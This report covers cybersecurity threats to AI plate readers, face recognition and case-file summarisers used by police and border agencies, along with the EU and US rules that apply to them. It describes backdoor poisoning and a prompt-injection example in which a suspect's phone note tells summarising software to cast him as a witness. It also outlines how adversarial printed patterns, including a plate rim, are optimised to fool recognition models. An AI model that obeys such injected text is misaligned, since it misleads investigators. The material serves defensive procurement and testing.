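# Cybersecurity and resilience standards for AI in policing, border control and public surveillance

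## How AI security systems work and where they can be attacked

An internal security system is one that police, border, customs or public-safety bodies use to detect, identify, track or assess people, vehicles or objects inside a country or at its borders. Plate readers, for example, are camera systems that detect passing vehicles and convert their number plates into searchable text. Face recognition compares a face from a live camera or a recording with stored photographs. Video analysis software finds people, objects or events in footage, and customs scanners flag suspicious shapes in X-ray images of luggage and freight. Some police forces also use language models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarise case files. All these products contain a model, which is software that learned its behaviour from examples, unlike a conventional program, which follows rules that somebody wrote.

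Some of these systems are very large. The British police's data protection assessment, *National ANPR Service* (2025), lists 12,076 camera sets and 1,878 mobile cameras, which together send over 100 million plate readings on an average day. (ANPR, short for automatic number plate recognition, is the British term for plate readers.) Flock Safety, a big American supplier, does not publish its total, but volunteers who map its cameras put the number above 100,000, Security Management reports.

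Security engineers sort attacks by what they damage. Confidentiality fails when someone sees data they have no right to see, as when a stalker looks up a victim's journeys in a plate database. Integrity fails when someone alters data or a result, for instance by deleting a stolen van from the list of wanted vehicles. Availability fails when users can't use the system when they need it, as when a thief cuts a camera's power cable. These terms apply to any computer. AI models are also open to other kinds of attack, and it is easiest to see where each one fits by following a single plate through the system.

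### One plate, from camera to patrol car

When a stolen van passes a roadside camera in the British network, the camera produces a close-up of the plate and, in most cases, an overview of the vehicle, and the system stores both with the time and place. American products often add the make, colour, body type and distinguishing marks, according to *How an Automatic License Plate Recognition System Works* (Lieberman, 2026), a Flock Safety guide. The cheapest attacks happen at this stage and need no computer. The driver can cover the plate or bolt on a copy of the plate from another van of the same model. The software reads a copied plate correctly, but the system then identifies the wrong van.

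Next, a model finds the plate in the image and turns it into characters. Cameras used to send their video to a data centre for this. Specialised chips now let many of them do it themselves, as the security researcher Matt Brown explains in Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran*. A Flock Safety product sheet instead describes cameras that send images to the cloud, where software identifies the characters. Buyers need to know where the model runs, because its location determines who can access it.

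An attacker can target the model in several ways. In an evasion attack, the driver adds something to the scene, such as a printed pattern beside the plate, that makes the model misread a B as an 8, so the system finds no match for the stolen van. An impersonation attack uses the same method to make the model read the plate as a specific other vehicle's number. In model theft, the attacker copies the model, for example from the memory of a camera removed from its pole, and can then test patterns at home until one works.

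Poisoning happens earlier, during training, before the system is installed. For example, a contractor who labels training photographs could write the wrong plate number under every picture that shows a certain bumper sticker. The finished model could then perform normally in every test and misread only vehicles with that sticker. Hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present is called a backdoor. Training may also continue after the sale. According to a copy of Flock Safety's plate-reader policy, the company uses less than one percent of customers' images, stripped of identifying information, to improve its services through machine learning. That share is small, but it allows images from the street to enter the training data, and a buyer can reasonably ask who checks them.

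The reading then travels from the roadside over a network. The British system encrypts data in transit and rejects connections from unauthorised networks. By contrast, when Brown took apart a plate reader of the sort that hangs over highways, he found it broadcasting video along with the plate, make and model of each car. An online search turned up more than 150 such cameras streaming openly to the internet. Researchers have also reported security flaws in Flock Safety's devices. An intruder could eavesdrop on the connection, and one who can also write to it could insert a false reading that places the van in a town it never visited.

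The readings are stored in a database. Britain keeps every reading for 12 months, including those of vehicles that nobody is looking for. The police concede in their assessment that many are never opened before they expire and that the period needs further justification. Flock Safety's default is 30 days. Retention periods, which privacy campaigners argue about, matter just as much for security because they determine how many records a thief could steal. At 100 million readings a day, a thief who copied a full year would have more than 36 billion records of where vehicles had been. Each agency given access also adds accounts that somebody could steal or misuse. The July 2026 edition of Britain's national standards, *NASPLE v3.5* (2026), added the Insolvency Service to the approved agencies.

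The system compares each reading with a watchlist, a database of plates, faces or names. British lists draw on the vehicle licensing agency, the motor insurers' bureau, the Police National Computer and entries by individual users, so a wrong entry can come from any of these four sources. An attacker who removes a vehicle from the list prevents it from triggering a match at any camera that uses the list, without needing a printed pattern to fool the cameras. Adding an innocent driver's plate can be worse, because it sends officers to stop someone who has no idea why.

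A match sends an alert to control-room staff and to a terminal in the patrol car. An attacker might block these alerts, or send so many false ones that officers stop paying attention. In the British design, the car carries its own copy of the list, so it can raise an alert even when the central system is offline. This adds some resilience, which is the ability to keep an essential service running during an attack or fault and to recover afterwards.

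An officer decides how to respond to a plate match. The College of Policing advises that a match should not replace other enquiries or the officer's discretion, which matters because a match can be wrong. Police often want an alert even when only some of the characters match. Schneier's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* quotes an interviewee who tries to train officers to notice when the plate they want is 34 DTM and the one in front of them is 34 10 DTM. Cameras also misread plates. Lieberman gives Flock Safety's character-reading accuracy as over 96%. If that figure counts whole plates, an error rate just under 4% on a network the size of Britain's would mean nearly four million misread plates a day, though most would match nothing on any list. The company has also said that only nine in a million of its alerts are flagged as inaccurate. Security Management could not verify this,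 and the figure leaves out errors that nobody flagged.

If a language model summarises the file after the stop, it can be attacked through prompt injection, in which the model follows text or images in the material it reads as if they were instructions. The van's driver might keep a note on his phone telling any software that reads it to describe the phone's owner as a witness. If the model follows the note, a detective who relies on the summary starts from the suspect's version of events.

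### What AI adds to ordinary insecurity

Most of what can go wrong along that route has nothing to do with AI. *Iran built a vast camera network to control dissent* (Kang and Mednick, 2026) reports that Paul Marrapese, a security engineer, discovered in 2019 that he could hack millions of cameras from his home office, and that a scan in 2026 found nearly three million unprotected feeds. The causes are ordinary, such as default passwords and software that nobody updates. Closed government networks are harder to enter, but Brown says their designers often assume no intruder will get in, so they put no passwords on the cameras inside.

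A rough way to tell which weaknesses are specific to AI is to imagine a clerk reading number plates off a screen in place of the model. A default password or a stolen watchlist would be just as dangerous, but a printed pattern that makes the software read a B as an 8 would probably not fool the clerk. Whoever controls a model's inputs or training data can steer its learned behaviour without breaking into anything. There is usually no faulty line of code to correct afterwards, so the developer has to retrain the model or put another check around it, and then test again.

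AI also increases how much an intruder can learn from hacked cameras. The Irish Times' *AI spying tools unnerve Putin as surveillance risks mount* (2026), a Financial Times follow-up from June, describes video search tools that accept ordinary language. Older products offered a few dozen preset searches, while the new ones can search thousands of cameras for two men handing over a bag or a recently repainted vehicle. Rotem Abeles, co-founder of Airis, which sells such a system, says that AI has cut this work from days to minutes. That is a seller's estimate, but Iran's experience is consistent with it. According to unnamed people in the same article, Iran also hacked cameras in Israel but got limited use out of them because it could not process the stream of images.

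Someone who steals a detective's password can use the search tool as well as the detective can. An intruder may get even more from cameras that analyse images themselves. Some of these cameras send digital representations of faces alongside the video, which an intruder can use to identify people even when the picture is grainy.

### Who attacks, and what they want

Suspects can use very simple methods to evade a recognition system. Israel used gait analysis, which recognises people by their walk, in its hunt for the Hamas leader Yahya Sinwar. Soldiers killed him in October 2024 in what the military called a chance encounter. He was wearing goggles and a scarf that covered his distinctive ears, and the drone filming him did not recognise him.

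Organised crime has longer-term interests. A smuggling gang that can read the watchlist knows which of its lorries to stop using, and one that can search past readings might identify unmarked police cars or find a witness. Gangs can also pay insiders, who already have passwords and plausible reasons to use them. An insider's motive may be money or something private, as with the officer who searched for his wife's car. Marrapese points out that one disloyal employee can compromise even a network that is disconnected from the internet.

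A malicious insider at a supplier may be able to reach every police force that bought the product through a single update account. The insider may be working for a criminal or a government, or acting on a grudge. Governments can also attack without recruiting an employee. Brown says that intelligence services are known to become the provider themselves, or to intercept equipment on its way to the buyer and modify it. Israel did something close to this in 2024, when it used shell companies to sell explosive pagers to Hezbollah.

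Protesters and dissidents may want to disable cameras or make their footage public. In 2022 the Mujahedeen-e-Khalq, an exiled Iranian opposition group, said it had broken into over 5,000 cameras around Tehran, and the city acknowledged a hack, according to Arab News' *Iran exiles claim disrupting Tehran’s surveillance cameras*. Another exile group had leaked footage of abuses inside Evin prison the year before. Most protesters only cover their faces, which is often lawful, and a specification should not put them in the same category as burglars.

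A foreign intelligence service that hacks surveillance cameras usually wants them to keep working so that it can watch through them. In The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use cameras to track troops, military targets in Israel, Ukraine*, Israel's cyber chief said that Iran hacked Israeli road and parking cameras during the June 2025 war to follow prominent people, and a street camera overlooking the Weizmann Institute shortly before a missile hit the institute. NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026) reports that hackers compromised more than 250 cameras in Israel between April 2025 and April 2026, some of them near strategic sites.

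### The Tehran traffic cameras

On February 28, 2026, an Israeli air strike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, at his offices near Pasteur Street in Tehran. Two days later, the Financial Times cited two unnamed people who said that nearly all of Tehran's traffic cameras had been hacked for years, and that their images were encrypted and sent to servers in Tel Aviv and southern Israel (reprinted in The News, *Israel hacked Tehran cameras, telco systems to hit Khamenei*, 2026).

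One of the two people singled out a camera that showed where the bodyguards and drivers of senior officials parked their own cars. Algorithms then added to a file on each guard: his address, hours of duty, route to work and, most usefully, whom he normally protected. Intelligence officers call the result a "pattern of life". The article doesn't explain the method in detail, but the logic is easy to infer. A car that appears in the same spot every working day links its driver to the compound, and other cameras along the road can show where it came from. Once an analyst knows which guards go with which official, the guards' arrival is a sign that the official is coming too. Another unnamed source said Israel ran social network analysis, a mathematical way of finding the important people in a web of contacts, over billions of data points.

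The cameras were one of hundreds of sources. Israel had also penetrated the mobile phone networks. On the day, it disrupted parts of about a dozen phone towers near Pasteur Street so that anyone calling to warn the guards would hear a busy signal. Hacked cameras and phones indicated that the meeting was on schedule. Both sources said the Americans had more concrete intelligence from a human informant. The CIA declined to comment.

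Three weeks later, Kang and Mednick of the Associated Press cited two anonymous sources, an intelligence official with knowledge of the operation and a person briefed on it. Both described the use of the cameras and the helpful angle, but only the person who had been briefed said that almost all the cameras were compromised. Neither outlet names its sources, so some of the same people may have spoken to both. The Israeli prime minister's office did not respond. *The Four Hour Cyber War on Iran* (Uren, 2026) notes that the chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledged cyber operations against Iranian "communications and sensor networks", but that falls well short of confirming a hack of traffic cameras.

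Iranian officials had said more, and earlier. In September 2025 the deputy chairman of the parliament's security committee complained that all the cameras at the country's intersections were in Israel's hands. Two months later a Tehran councillor implicitly confirmed that images from the traffic network had gone abroad, according to Iran International's *Tehran city official confirms traffic-camera images were used by Israel* (2025). These statements make the break-in quite credible. They can't establish what part the cameras played in the assassination, which had not yet happened. The strike might have gone ahead without the cameras, since there was an informant in place and the leader did not live in hiding.

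Nobody has publicly established how the intruders got in, either. Brown suspects a private network that was hard to enter but had weak security inside. The director of Russia's FSB security service blamed software "backdoors" in a speech warning his own officials about Russian cameras. Iran's foreign minister said in July 2026 that the breach behind the strike "likely still exists", and Israel National News' *Iran FM admits suspected Israeli intelligence leak inside regime likely still exists* (2026) connects his remark with fears of an insider leak. Passwords on the cameras would help against the weakness Brown suspects but do little about backdoors or an insider leak.

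The wide coverage that made Tehran's camera network useful to the Iranian authorities also made it valuable to Israel. Iran installed tens of thousands of cameras in the capital in response to protests, and *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* (Berman, 2026) reports that the authorities are believed to use them to identify and pursue opponents. The government installed more cameras during the protests of December 2025, and a regional official told the Financial Times that Israel tapped those too and learned about the membership of the Basij, the paramilitary force Iran uses for internal security. Cameras can also give attackers a way into other systems. An Iranian general claims that a 2022 cyberattack on the Khuzestan steel plant began in the plant's cameras, according to *Iranian general claims Israel, US spy via Tehran surveillance cameras* (Moser).

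Russia responded by shutting down parts of the separate camera system that protects Vladimir Putin until engineers had tried to isolate it from the internet, two people told the Financial Times. Iran cut the whole country off the internet about four hours into the attacks, though Uren doubts that hostile hacking was the only reason. Disconnecting cameras stops intruders from watching through them, but it may also stop the owner from doing so unless someone specified beforehand that the cameras and their local functions must keep working without an outside connection.

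### Laws, standards and guidance

Whether a requirement is compulsory depends on the kind of document that sets it. A legislature passes laws, usually in broad terms, and courts or regulators enforce them. A standard turns a broad aim into requirements that can be checked, and it is voluntary until a law, a contract or a condition of access makes it compulsory. Guidance recommends a course of action and leaves room for judgement. All three apply to automatic number plate recognition (ANPR) in Britain. The Data Protection Act 2018 requires personal data to be accurate and up to date. *National ANPR standards for policing and law enforcement* (2024) requires police to review their lists of wanted vehicles at least every 28 days, and the lists to be deleted automatically no more than 56 days after their last revision. Parliament did not set these limits, but forces must comply with them to use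 the national network. The College of Policing's advice on what to do after a match is guidance, and it depends on officers taking the time to look at the plate.

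## Which laws and standards apply

The same roadside camera can feed a plate reader, a face search and a tool that summarises case files, and each may fall under different rules. The rules depend mostly on what a system is for and who uses it. An organisation can work out which rules apply to a system by listing its functions separately and recording, for each one, the purpose, the body that uses it, the supplier, the databases it draws on and the date the supplier first sold that model.

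### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or AI Act, imposes security duties on "high-risk" systems, and its Annex III lists the uses that count as high-risk. The biometric uses include remote identification, such as searching a crowd for faces on a watchlist, but not one-to-one checks that a traveller matches their passport. The police uses include lie detectors and tools that evaluate the reliability of evidence, assess the risk that someone will offend or become a victim, or profile people during an investigation. The border uses include lie detectors, risk assessments of travellers, tools that help to decide asylum and visa applications, and systems that detect, recognise or identify people, except for the verification of travel documents.

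Annex III does not list plate readers. A number plate is not a biometric feature, so software that only reads plates and compares them with a list of stolen vehicles is probably not high-risk. Police who use the same readings to work out one driver's habits may well be profiling a person, which is listed. Customs scanners are probably covered if they look for people hidden in lorries at the border, but probably not if they look for weapons in freight. A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow or preparatory task, but this exception never applies to a system that profiles people.

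Since February 2025 the EU AI Act has banned police from using live face recognition in public places except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim or stopping an imminent terrorist attack. Those uses need a national law and authorisation from a judge or independent authority.

Article 2(3), as marked up in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), excludes from the Act systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of body is involved. A private contractor working for an intelligence service can therefore benefit from the exclusion, and a police force doesn't qualify merely because it is a police force. The word "exclusively" is important for shared camera networks because, according to the Act's preamble, a system sold for both national security and law enforcement stays within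 the Act. However, an intelligence service that borrows a police system for its own purposes need not follow the Act for that use.

Most of the security duties fall on the provider, the body that develops a system or sells it under its own name. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, has lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee it. A deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. For example, a city that bought software to count pedestrians and later uses it to identify them would take on the provider's duties, and it probably wouldn't have the original supplier's documents.

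### What Article 15 demands

Article 15 contains the Act's security requirements for high-risk systems. Its first paragraph requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, but gives no figures. Under the second, the European Commission is to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which puts no duty on providers. The third requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used, in the instructions for use. A buyer can hold the provider to that declaration, but should ask under what conditions the provider measured the accuracy.

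The fourth paragraph deals with robustness, meaning how well the system copes with errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems. Measures can include backups and fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, the provider must also reduce the risk that its biased outputs will feed back into it. For example, software might flag one district often, leading the police to send more patrols there, and the extra stops could then become new training data.

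The fifth paragraph requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, evasion attacks, confidentiality attacks and flaws in the model. The paragraph hardly covers misuse by authorised users, one of the most common abuses, such as an officer using a valid password to look up a former partner's car without altering anything. It also does not define "appropriate", so a supplier and a police force may disagree about whether to pay for protection against a threat such as a printed pattern on a van.

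### When the duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Nine days earlier, the EU published an amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which moved the date for Annex III uses to December 2, 2027. According to the preamble, the date was moved because the technical standards and the national authorities meant to supervise the rules were late.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market on the new date only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 in any case. A system counts as being on the market from the date the supplier first sold that type and model. If a supplier sells the first copy of a face-search product in November 2027, a police force could buy another copy in 2029, and neither the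 supplier nor the force would have to meet Article 15 until August 2030.

This gives suppliers a reason to launch early and then avoid redesigning the product. The preamble does not settle whether retraining a model counts as a significant change. This matters a great deal for products whose suppliers retrain the model every few months, so buyers would do better to write a compliance date into the contract.

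The large EU databases have a separate deadline. They include the Schengen Information System, which holds alerts on wanted people and stolen vehicles, and the Entry/Exit System, which records travellers from outside the EU. Under Article 111(1), AI components of these databases that enter service before August 2, 2027 have until December 31, 2030 to comply. The Omnibus rewrote Article 111(2) but left Article 111(1) unchanged, so this deadline still stands. Components that enter service between August 2 and December 2, 2027 miss the cut-off and seem to fall under the general rule, which would give them an earlier deadline than older components.

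### The draft standard behind Article 15

A harmonised standard is a European standard that gives a "presumption of conformity" once the EU cites it in its Official Journal. A supplier that follows it can then expect regulators to accept that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The candidate for Article 15(5) is CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), a draft (prEN 18282) from the two main European standards bodies.

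Under the draft, the provider first describes the circumstances in which the system works, then identifies its vulnerabilities, the threats that could exploit them and the resulting risks. For a plate reader, one circumstance is that anybody can drive any plate past it. A vulnerability might be that certain marks beside a B make the model read it as an 8, and the threat would be a thief who knows this. To judge the risk, the provider combines the probability of such an attack with the harm it would do. The provider chooses measures only after these steps, and must test them and document the whole analysis. This order helps buyers because the supplier has to show which weakness each defence addresses.

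The measures form a grid. The rows are data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, and for each of these the draft has separate clauses on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. The evasion row for a plate reader might look like this:

- **Prevent:** train the model on altered plates so that fewer patterns work.
- **Detect:** flag a plate whose registered make and colour do not match the vehicle in the picture.
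- **Respond:** send the flagged reading to a person before anyone acts on it.
- **Resolve:** retrain the model and test it against the pattern again.
- **Control:** limit the damage from the patterns that still get through, for example by comparing readings from several cameras.

A supplier that offers only better training has filled one of the five boxes in the row. Filling all five doesn't show that any of the measures works, so the draft also has clauses on testing and acceptance criteria. Another clause covers generative AI, and the draft's definitions include prompt injection, whether a user types the instructions or someone hides them in a document.

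CEN-CENELEC's draft standard prEN 18282 leaves conventional IT security to other standards. The roadside plate reader that Matt Brown found broadcasting its video to the internet could have had a measure in every category the draft covers and still exposed its video. A contract that requires only conformity with prEN 18282 would not address most of the weaknesses that attackers are known to have used against cameras.

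The draft does not guarantee protection against all attacks. Where a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify the choice in the technical documentation. Buyers should ask to read those justifications, because the supplier has to state there what it could not do. The draft can also apply to systems that are not high-risk, so a police force may ask for it in a plate-reader contract even if Article 15 doesn't cover the product.

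The draft went to the national standards bodies for comment on May 7, 2026. In mid-2026 a standards catalogue listed it as not harmonised, with a publication date of January 12, 2027. Publication alone would not create a presumption of conformity, which also requires citation in the Official Journal. A contract that refers to the draft should name the May 2026 edition, since the text can change without notice.

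### ETSI's baseline and the British code

ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), numbered EN 304 223, on December 8, 2025. National standards bodies had until September 30, 2026 to endorse it. The standard is voluntary, and it gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act because it was not drafted as the harmonised standard for Article 15. But it is broader than prEN 18282, covering AI systems whether or not they are high-risk and the infrastructure that prEN 18282 leaves out.

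The standard has 13 principles in five phases. The last column below suggests how a police force and its supplier might share the work.

| Phase | Principles | In a plate-reader contract |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. design for security; 3. evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. enable human responsibility | The supplier designs for hostile inputs. The force describes its roads and opponents. Both train their staff. |
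| Development | 5. Identify and protect assets; 6. secure the infrastructure; 7. secure the supply chain; 8. document data, models and prompts; 9. test and evaluate | The supplier documents and tests the model. The force protects its own network and watchlist. |
| Deployment | 10. Communicate with users and affected people | The supplier explains the limits. The force passes them on to officers. |
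| Maintenance | 11. Provide updates and patches; 12. monitor behaviour | The supplier issues updates. The force installs them and watches for changes in performance. |
| End of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | Both account for every copy, including those in cameras taken off their poles. |

The standard derives from the UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*, which dates from January 2025. Hunton's *UK Publishes AI Cyber Security Code of Practice and Implementation Guide* reported at the time that the government intended to submit the code to ETSI as the basis for an international standard. The code remains voluntary in Britain, but its provisions use the word "shall". For example, organisations' security training "shall include AI security content", in the copy kept by AGORA's *UK Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI*. A buyer can make that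 wording binding on a supplier by writing the code into the contract.

The code divides responsibility slightly differently from the AI Act. Its developers correspond to the Act's providers and its system operators to deployers, according to Lewis Silkin's *Setting minimum expectations for AI cyber security with the UK's new Code* (2025). It adds data custodians, whom Deloitte's *Navigating the AI frontier* describes as those who control data permissions and the integrity of the data used to train and run a system. This role is useful in policing because the accuracy of the British plate watchlist depends on agencies that supply its entries but neither make nor operate the plate reader. One body can hold several roles. A police force that runs a face search, keeps the watchlist and adapts the model to its own photographs is an operator, a custodian and a developer, and should expect the duties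 of all three.

### Product security and the security of organisations

Two other EU laws deal with the conventional weaknesses that prEN 18282 does not cover. The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements, including cameras, software and any remote processing that a product needs to work. Manufacturers will have to design these products securely, for instance without default passwords, and fix vulnerabilities during a support period. According to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the law should apply in full by the end of 2027; the exact date is December 11. The duty to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting began on September 11, 2026. Products already on the market before December 2027 are exempt from the design requirements unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them, so most of the surveillance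 cameras now installed will never have to meet them.

The Cyber Resilience Act exempts products developed or modified exclusively for national security or defence, and products designed specifically to process classified information. It has no exemption for law enforcement, so it covers an ordinary plate reader or body camera sold to the police. A high-risk AI product that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's essential requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, provided that the manufacturer's declaration demonstrates the level of protection that Article 15 requires. A buyer should check that the risk assessment behind this declaration considered poisoning and evasion as well as passwords and updates.

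The NIS2 Directive requires organisations in critical sectors to manage cyber risks, including those from their suppliers, and to report serious incidents. Public administration is one of these sectors, but the directive excludes public bodies, such as police forces, that work in national security, public security, defence or law enforcement. Member states may also exempt companies from the main duties for services they provide only to such bodies. Each member state decides whether the directive covers local government, including cities.

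Police forces have no duty under NIS2 to run their networks securely, even though the cameras they buy and connect to them must be secure. An older data protection law, the Law Enforcement Directive of 2016, partly fills this gap. It requires police to control access to their equipment and data, record who entered what data, and be able to restore systems after an interruption. These duties already apply, but they cover only personal data and do not specifically address the risk that a printed pattern could deceive an AI model.

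### The argument over security exemptions

Statewatch, a civil liberties group that monitors policing and borders in Europe, criticised the AI Act's exemptions for police, migration and security bodies in *Automating Authority* (2025). The exemptions are a concern because these bodies hold more power over people than most other users of AI, and people cannot choose which of them to deal with. The Act also puts police and border systems in a non-public part of the EU's register, which makes it hard for outsiders to find out what is in use. Most of the criticism concerns rights and discrimination, but the exclusion in Article 2(3) also removes the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15, so the Act does not require an intelligence service's face-recognition system to resist poisoning.

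Critics also worry about how counter-terrorism work is classified, because it involves both intelligence services and police, and the government that wants the exemption makes the initial decision.

Governments have a legal and a practical reason for exempting national security systems from EU rules. The EU's founding treaty leaves national security as the sole responsibility of each member state, so the EU may lack the power to regulate it. The Court of Justice limited that argument in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), which held that a government can't escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security. But that case concerned duties imposed on telephone and internet companies, and it left states more room when their own services act directly. The practical reason is that a file listing a surveillance system's weaknesses would help a hostile intelligence service, and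 a civilian regulator that collected such files from 27 countries would be an obvious target. Governments can add that exempt systems often have to meet separate, and sometimes stricter, rules for classified information.

The legal answer is the stronger of the two. Secrecy is a good reason to have people with security clearance carry out inspections behind closed doors, but a weak reason to have no security requirements for them to check. Under the AI Act, when a police or immigration authority is the provider of a high-risk system, the technical documentation stays on its premises and only cleared staff of the regulator may see it. National parliaments could adopt the same arrangement for their intelligence services without EU action. Outsiders cannot judge whether exempt systems are less secure, but Brown describes unprotected cameras on closed government networks, which is a reason not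 to take the security of exempt systems on trust.

### American rules

No federal law in the United States sets requirements like those of Article 15 of the EU AI Act for AI in local policing. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance instead. Its Cyber AI Profile, released as a preliminary draft in December 2025, applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to three tasks: securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. The first matters most to a buyer of licence plate readers. The profile is voluntary, as any final version would be.

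NIST is also preparing control overlays for AI. An overlay selects and adapts controls for a particular kind of system from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of more than a thousand security controls. The August 2025 concept paper proposed separate overlays for generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers. Face recognition and plate reading fit best under predictive AI. Federal agencies must already use the catalogue, so the overlays may affect Customs and Border Protection well before they affect city police departments.

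The rule with real force for a city is the FBI's Criminal Justice Information Services (CJIS) Security Policy. Agencies that want information from the FBI's databases must accept it, and so must contractors who handle that information. Its requirements cover areas such as encryption, multi-factor authentication, background checks and access records, and the FBI has been rewriting it to follow NIST's catalogue. Auditors check compliance, and an agency that fails can lose access. The policy protects only criminal justice information, and readings that a city collects with its own cameras do not automatically count. For example, it may well protect a watchlist entry drawn from the FBI's database but not the records of other cars that passed the camera.

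The table shows what force each document has in December 2026.

| Document | Force | Applies to |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on most live face recognition by police | Binding now | Police in the EU |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Law, but applies from December 2, 2027, with later dates for many existing systems | Providers of high-risk systems |
| prEN 18282 | Draft | Nobody, unless a contract adopts it |
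| EN 304 223 | Finished, voluntary | Those who adopt it |
| UK code of practice | Voluntary | Those who adopt it |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting binding now, the rest from December 11, 2027 | Manufacturers |
| NIS2 | Binding through national laws | Critical sectors, but not police |
| Law Enforcement Directive | Binding through national laws | Police in the EU, for personal data |
| NIST profile and overlays | Voluntary for cities, some parts still in preparation | Those who adopt them |
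| CJIS Security Policy | Binding as a condition of access | Agencies and contractors that handle FBI information |

### One camera network in two cities

A hypothetical city installs 300 roadside cameras in early 2027. Its IT department runs the network. The police use it to match number plates against a list of stolen cars and to search recorded video for suspects' faces. They also use a language model to summarise case files. The supplier hosts everything in its own cloud and first sold each product in 2026.

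If the city is in the EU, the face search is high-risk because it identifies people at a distance. Since the supplier was already selling it before December 2027, Article 15 need not apply until August 2, 2030 unless the design changes significantly. Article 15 will probably never apply to the plate matching as long as the police don't use it to profile drivers. The language model is probably outside Annex III if it only shortens documents, but a version that rates how credible each witness is would be covered because it would evaluate evidence. If the police later switch the face search to live video, the ban applies immediately, regardless of when the system was sold.

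The cameras went on sale before the Cyber Resilience Act applied in full, so its design rules don't cover them, though their manufacturer must already report vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. The IT department may fall under NIS2 if the country has included local government, but the police do not. Data protection law requires both to secure the personal data they hold. So for about three years, this city would have duties in force about data and access, but no specific legal duty to check whether a pattern on a T-shirt defeats its face search.

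If the same network were in California, the CJIS Security Policy would govern the list of stolen cars, if it comes from the FBI, and any case files that contain criminal justice information. The supplier's employees with access to that information would need background checks. State law covers some of the rest by requiring operators of plate readers to maintain reasonable security and keep records of who looks at the data. Since 2020, it has also required connected devices to have either a unique password or a step that forces the user to set a new one. If federal grants pay for the cameras, a 2018 federal law bars equipment from certain Chinese manufacturers, including Hikvision and Dahua.

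A city in another state might be subject only to the FBI's policy and the grant rule. Neither state would have a general rule requiring tests of the models against evasion or poisoning, and the United States, unlike the EU, has no date set for such a rule to take effect. However, the American police department already has an outside auditor for part of its conventional security, and NIS2 does not provide one for its European counterpart.

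Either city can close much of the gap through its contract. It could require EN 304 223 for the whole system and the grid from the May 2026 draft for every model, including the plate reader, which the law probably doesn't cover. It would also need an internal policy binding its police and IT departments, because a supplier can't guarantee that officers will protect their passwords.

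## Testing whether vehicle and object recognition can be deceived

A buyer who wants proof that a plate reader or vehicle detector resists evasion has to specify a test, and the result depends heavily on how the test is set up. A pattern that hides a car from a detector in a simulation can make little difference in a real car park.

### Why a printed pattern changes what a model reports

A detector gives each possible object in an image a confidence score and reports the object only if the score passes a threshold. The score comes from many small calculations on the pixels, each of which raises or lowers it slightly. Someone with a copy of the model can work out which way changing each pixel would move the score. If an image has 10,000 pixels and an attacker can shift each one's contribution by 0.001 in the same direction, the shifts add up to 10, which may be far more than is needed to change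 the result. A person looking at the altered image still sees a car, because human vision doesn't add up pixels in this way.

A printed pattern covers only part of the image but can change that part greatly. *Street-Legal Physical-World Adversarial Rim for License Plates* (Kalidasu and Ganapathy, 2026) states that such patterns produce signals inside the model strong enough to outweigh those from the real object.

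To make a pattern, a tester starts with random colours, inserts them into photographs of the target and runs the model. Software calculates how a small change to each colour would affect the model's score, adjusts the colours slightly towards the score the tester wants, and repeats this many times without changing the model. A pattern tuned to one photograph would probably fail on the next, because moving the camera by a metre shifts every pixel. The tester therefore uses photographs taken from many distances and angles and in different light, and looks for the pattern that works best on average. Favouring broad areas of colour also helps, because printers reproduce fine speckle badly and distant cameras can't capture it.

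An attacker who lacks a copy of the model can build the pattern on a similar public model and hope it also works on the target, or try different patterns and watch how the system responds.

### A printed rim around a number plate

Kalidasu and Ganapathy, of the University of Texas at Austin, named their attack SPAR, for Street-legal Physical Adversarial Rim. The rim is a poster that sits behind the number plate and sticks out on all sides like a picture frame, without covering any characters. They argue from Texas statutes and court rulings that the rim is legal in the state. If they are right, Texas police could not ticket drivers just for displaying one, and plate readers would have to work despite it.

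The attack targeted fast-alpr, a free number plate reader whose weights, the numbers a model learns in training, anyone can download. The pattern was optimised on 240 of 300 photographs of one car, taken by day, in the evening and at night. Commercial AI coding assistants wrote all the code and suggested the paper's two main technical ideas. The attack cost less than $100, about half of it for printing.

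The experiment used two rims, one made to disrupt reading and the other to make the software report a chosen number that differed from the real one by two characters. The car was photographed with each rim and with none, from a grid of positions 5 to 50 feet away and up to 20 feet to either side. This was repeated in full sun, at dusk, at night under dim street lights and at night with a camera flash. In sunlight, a drone was also used to photograph it from higher up.

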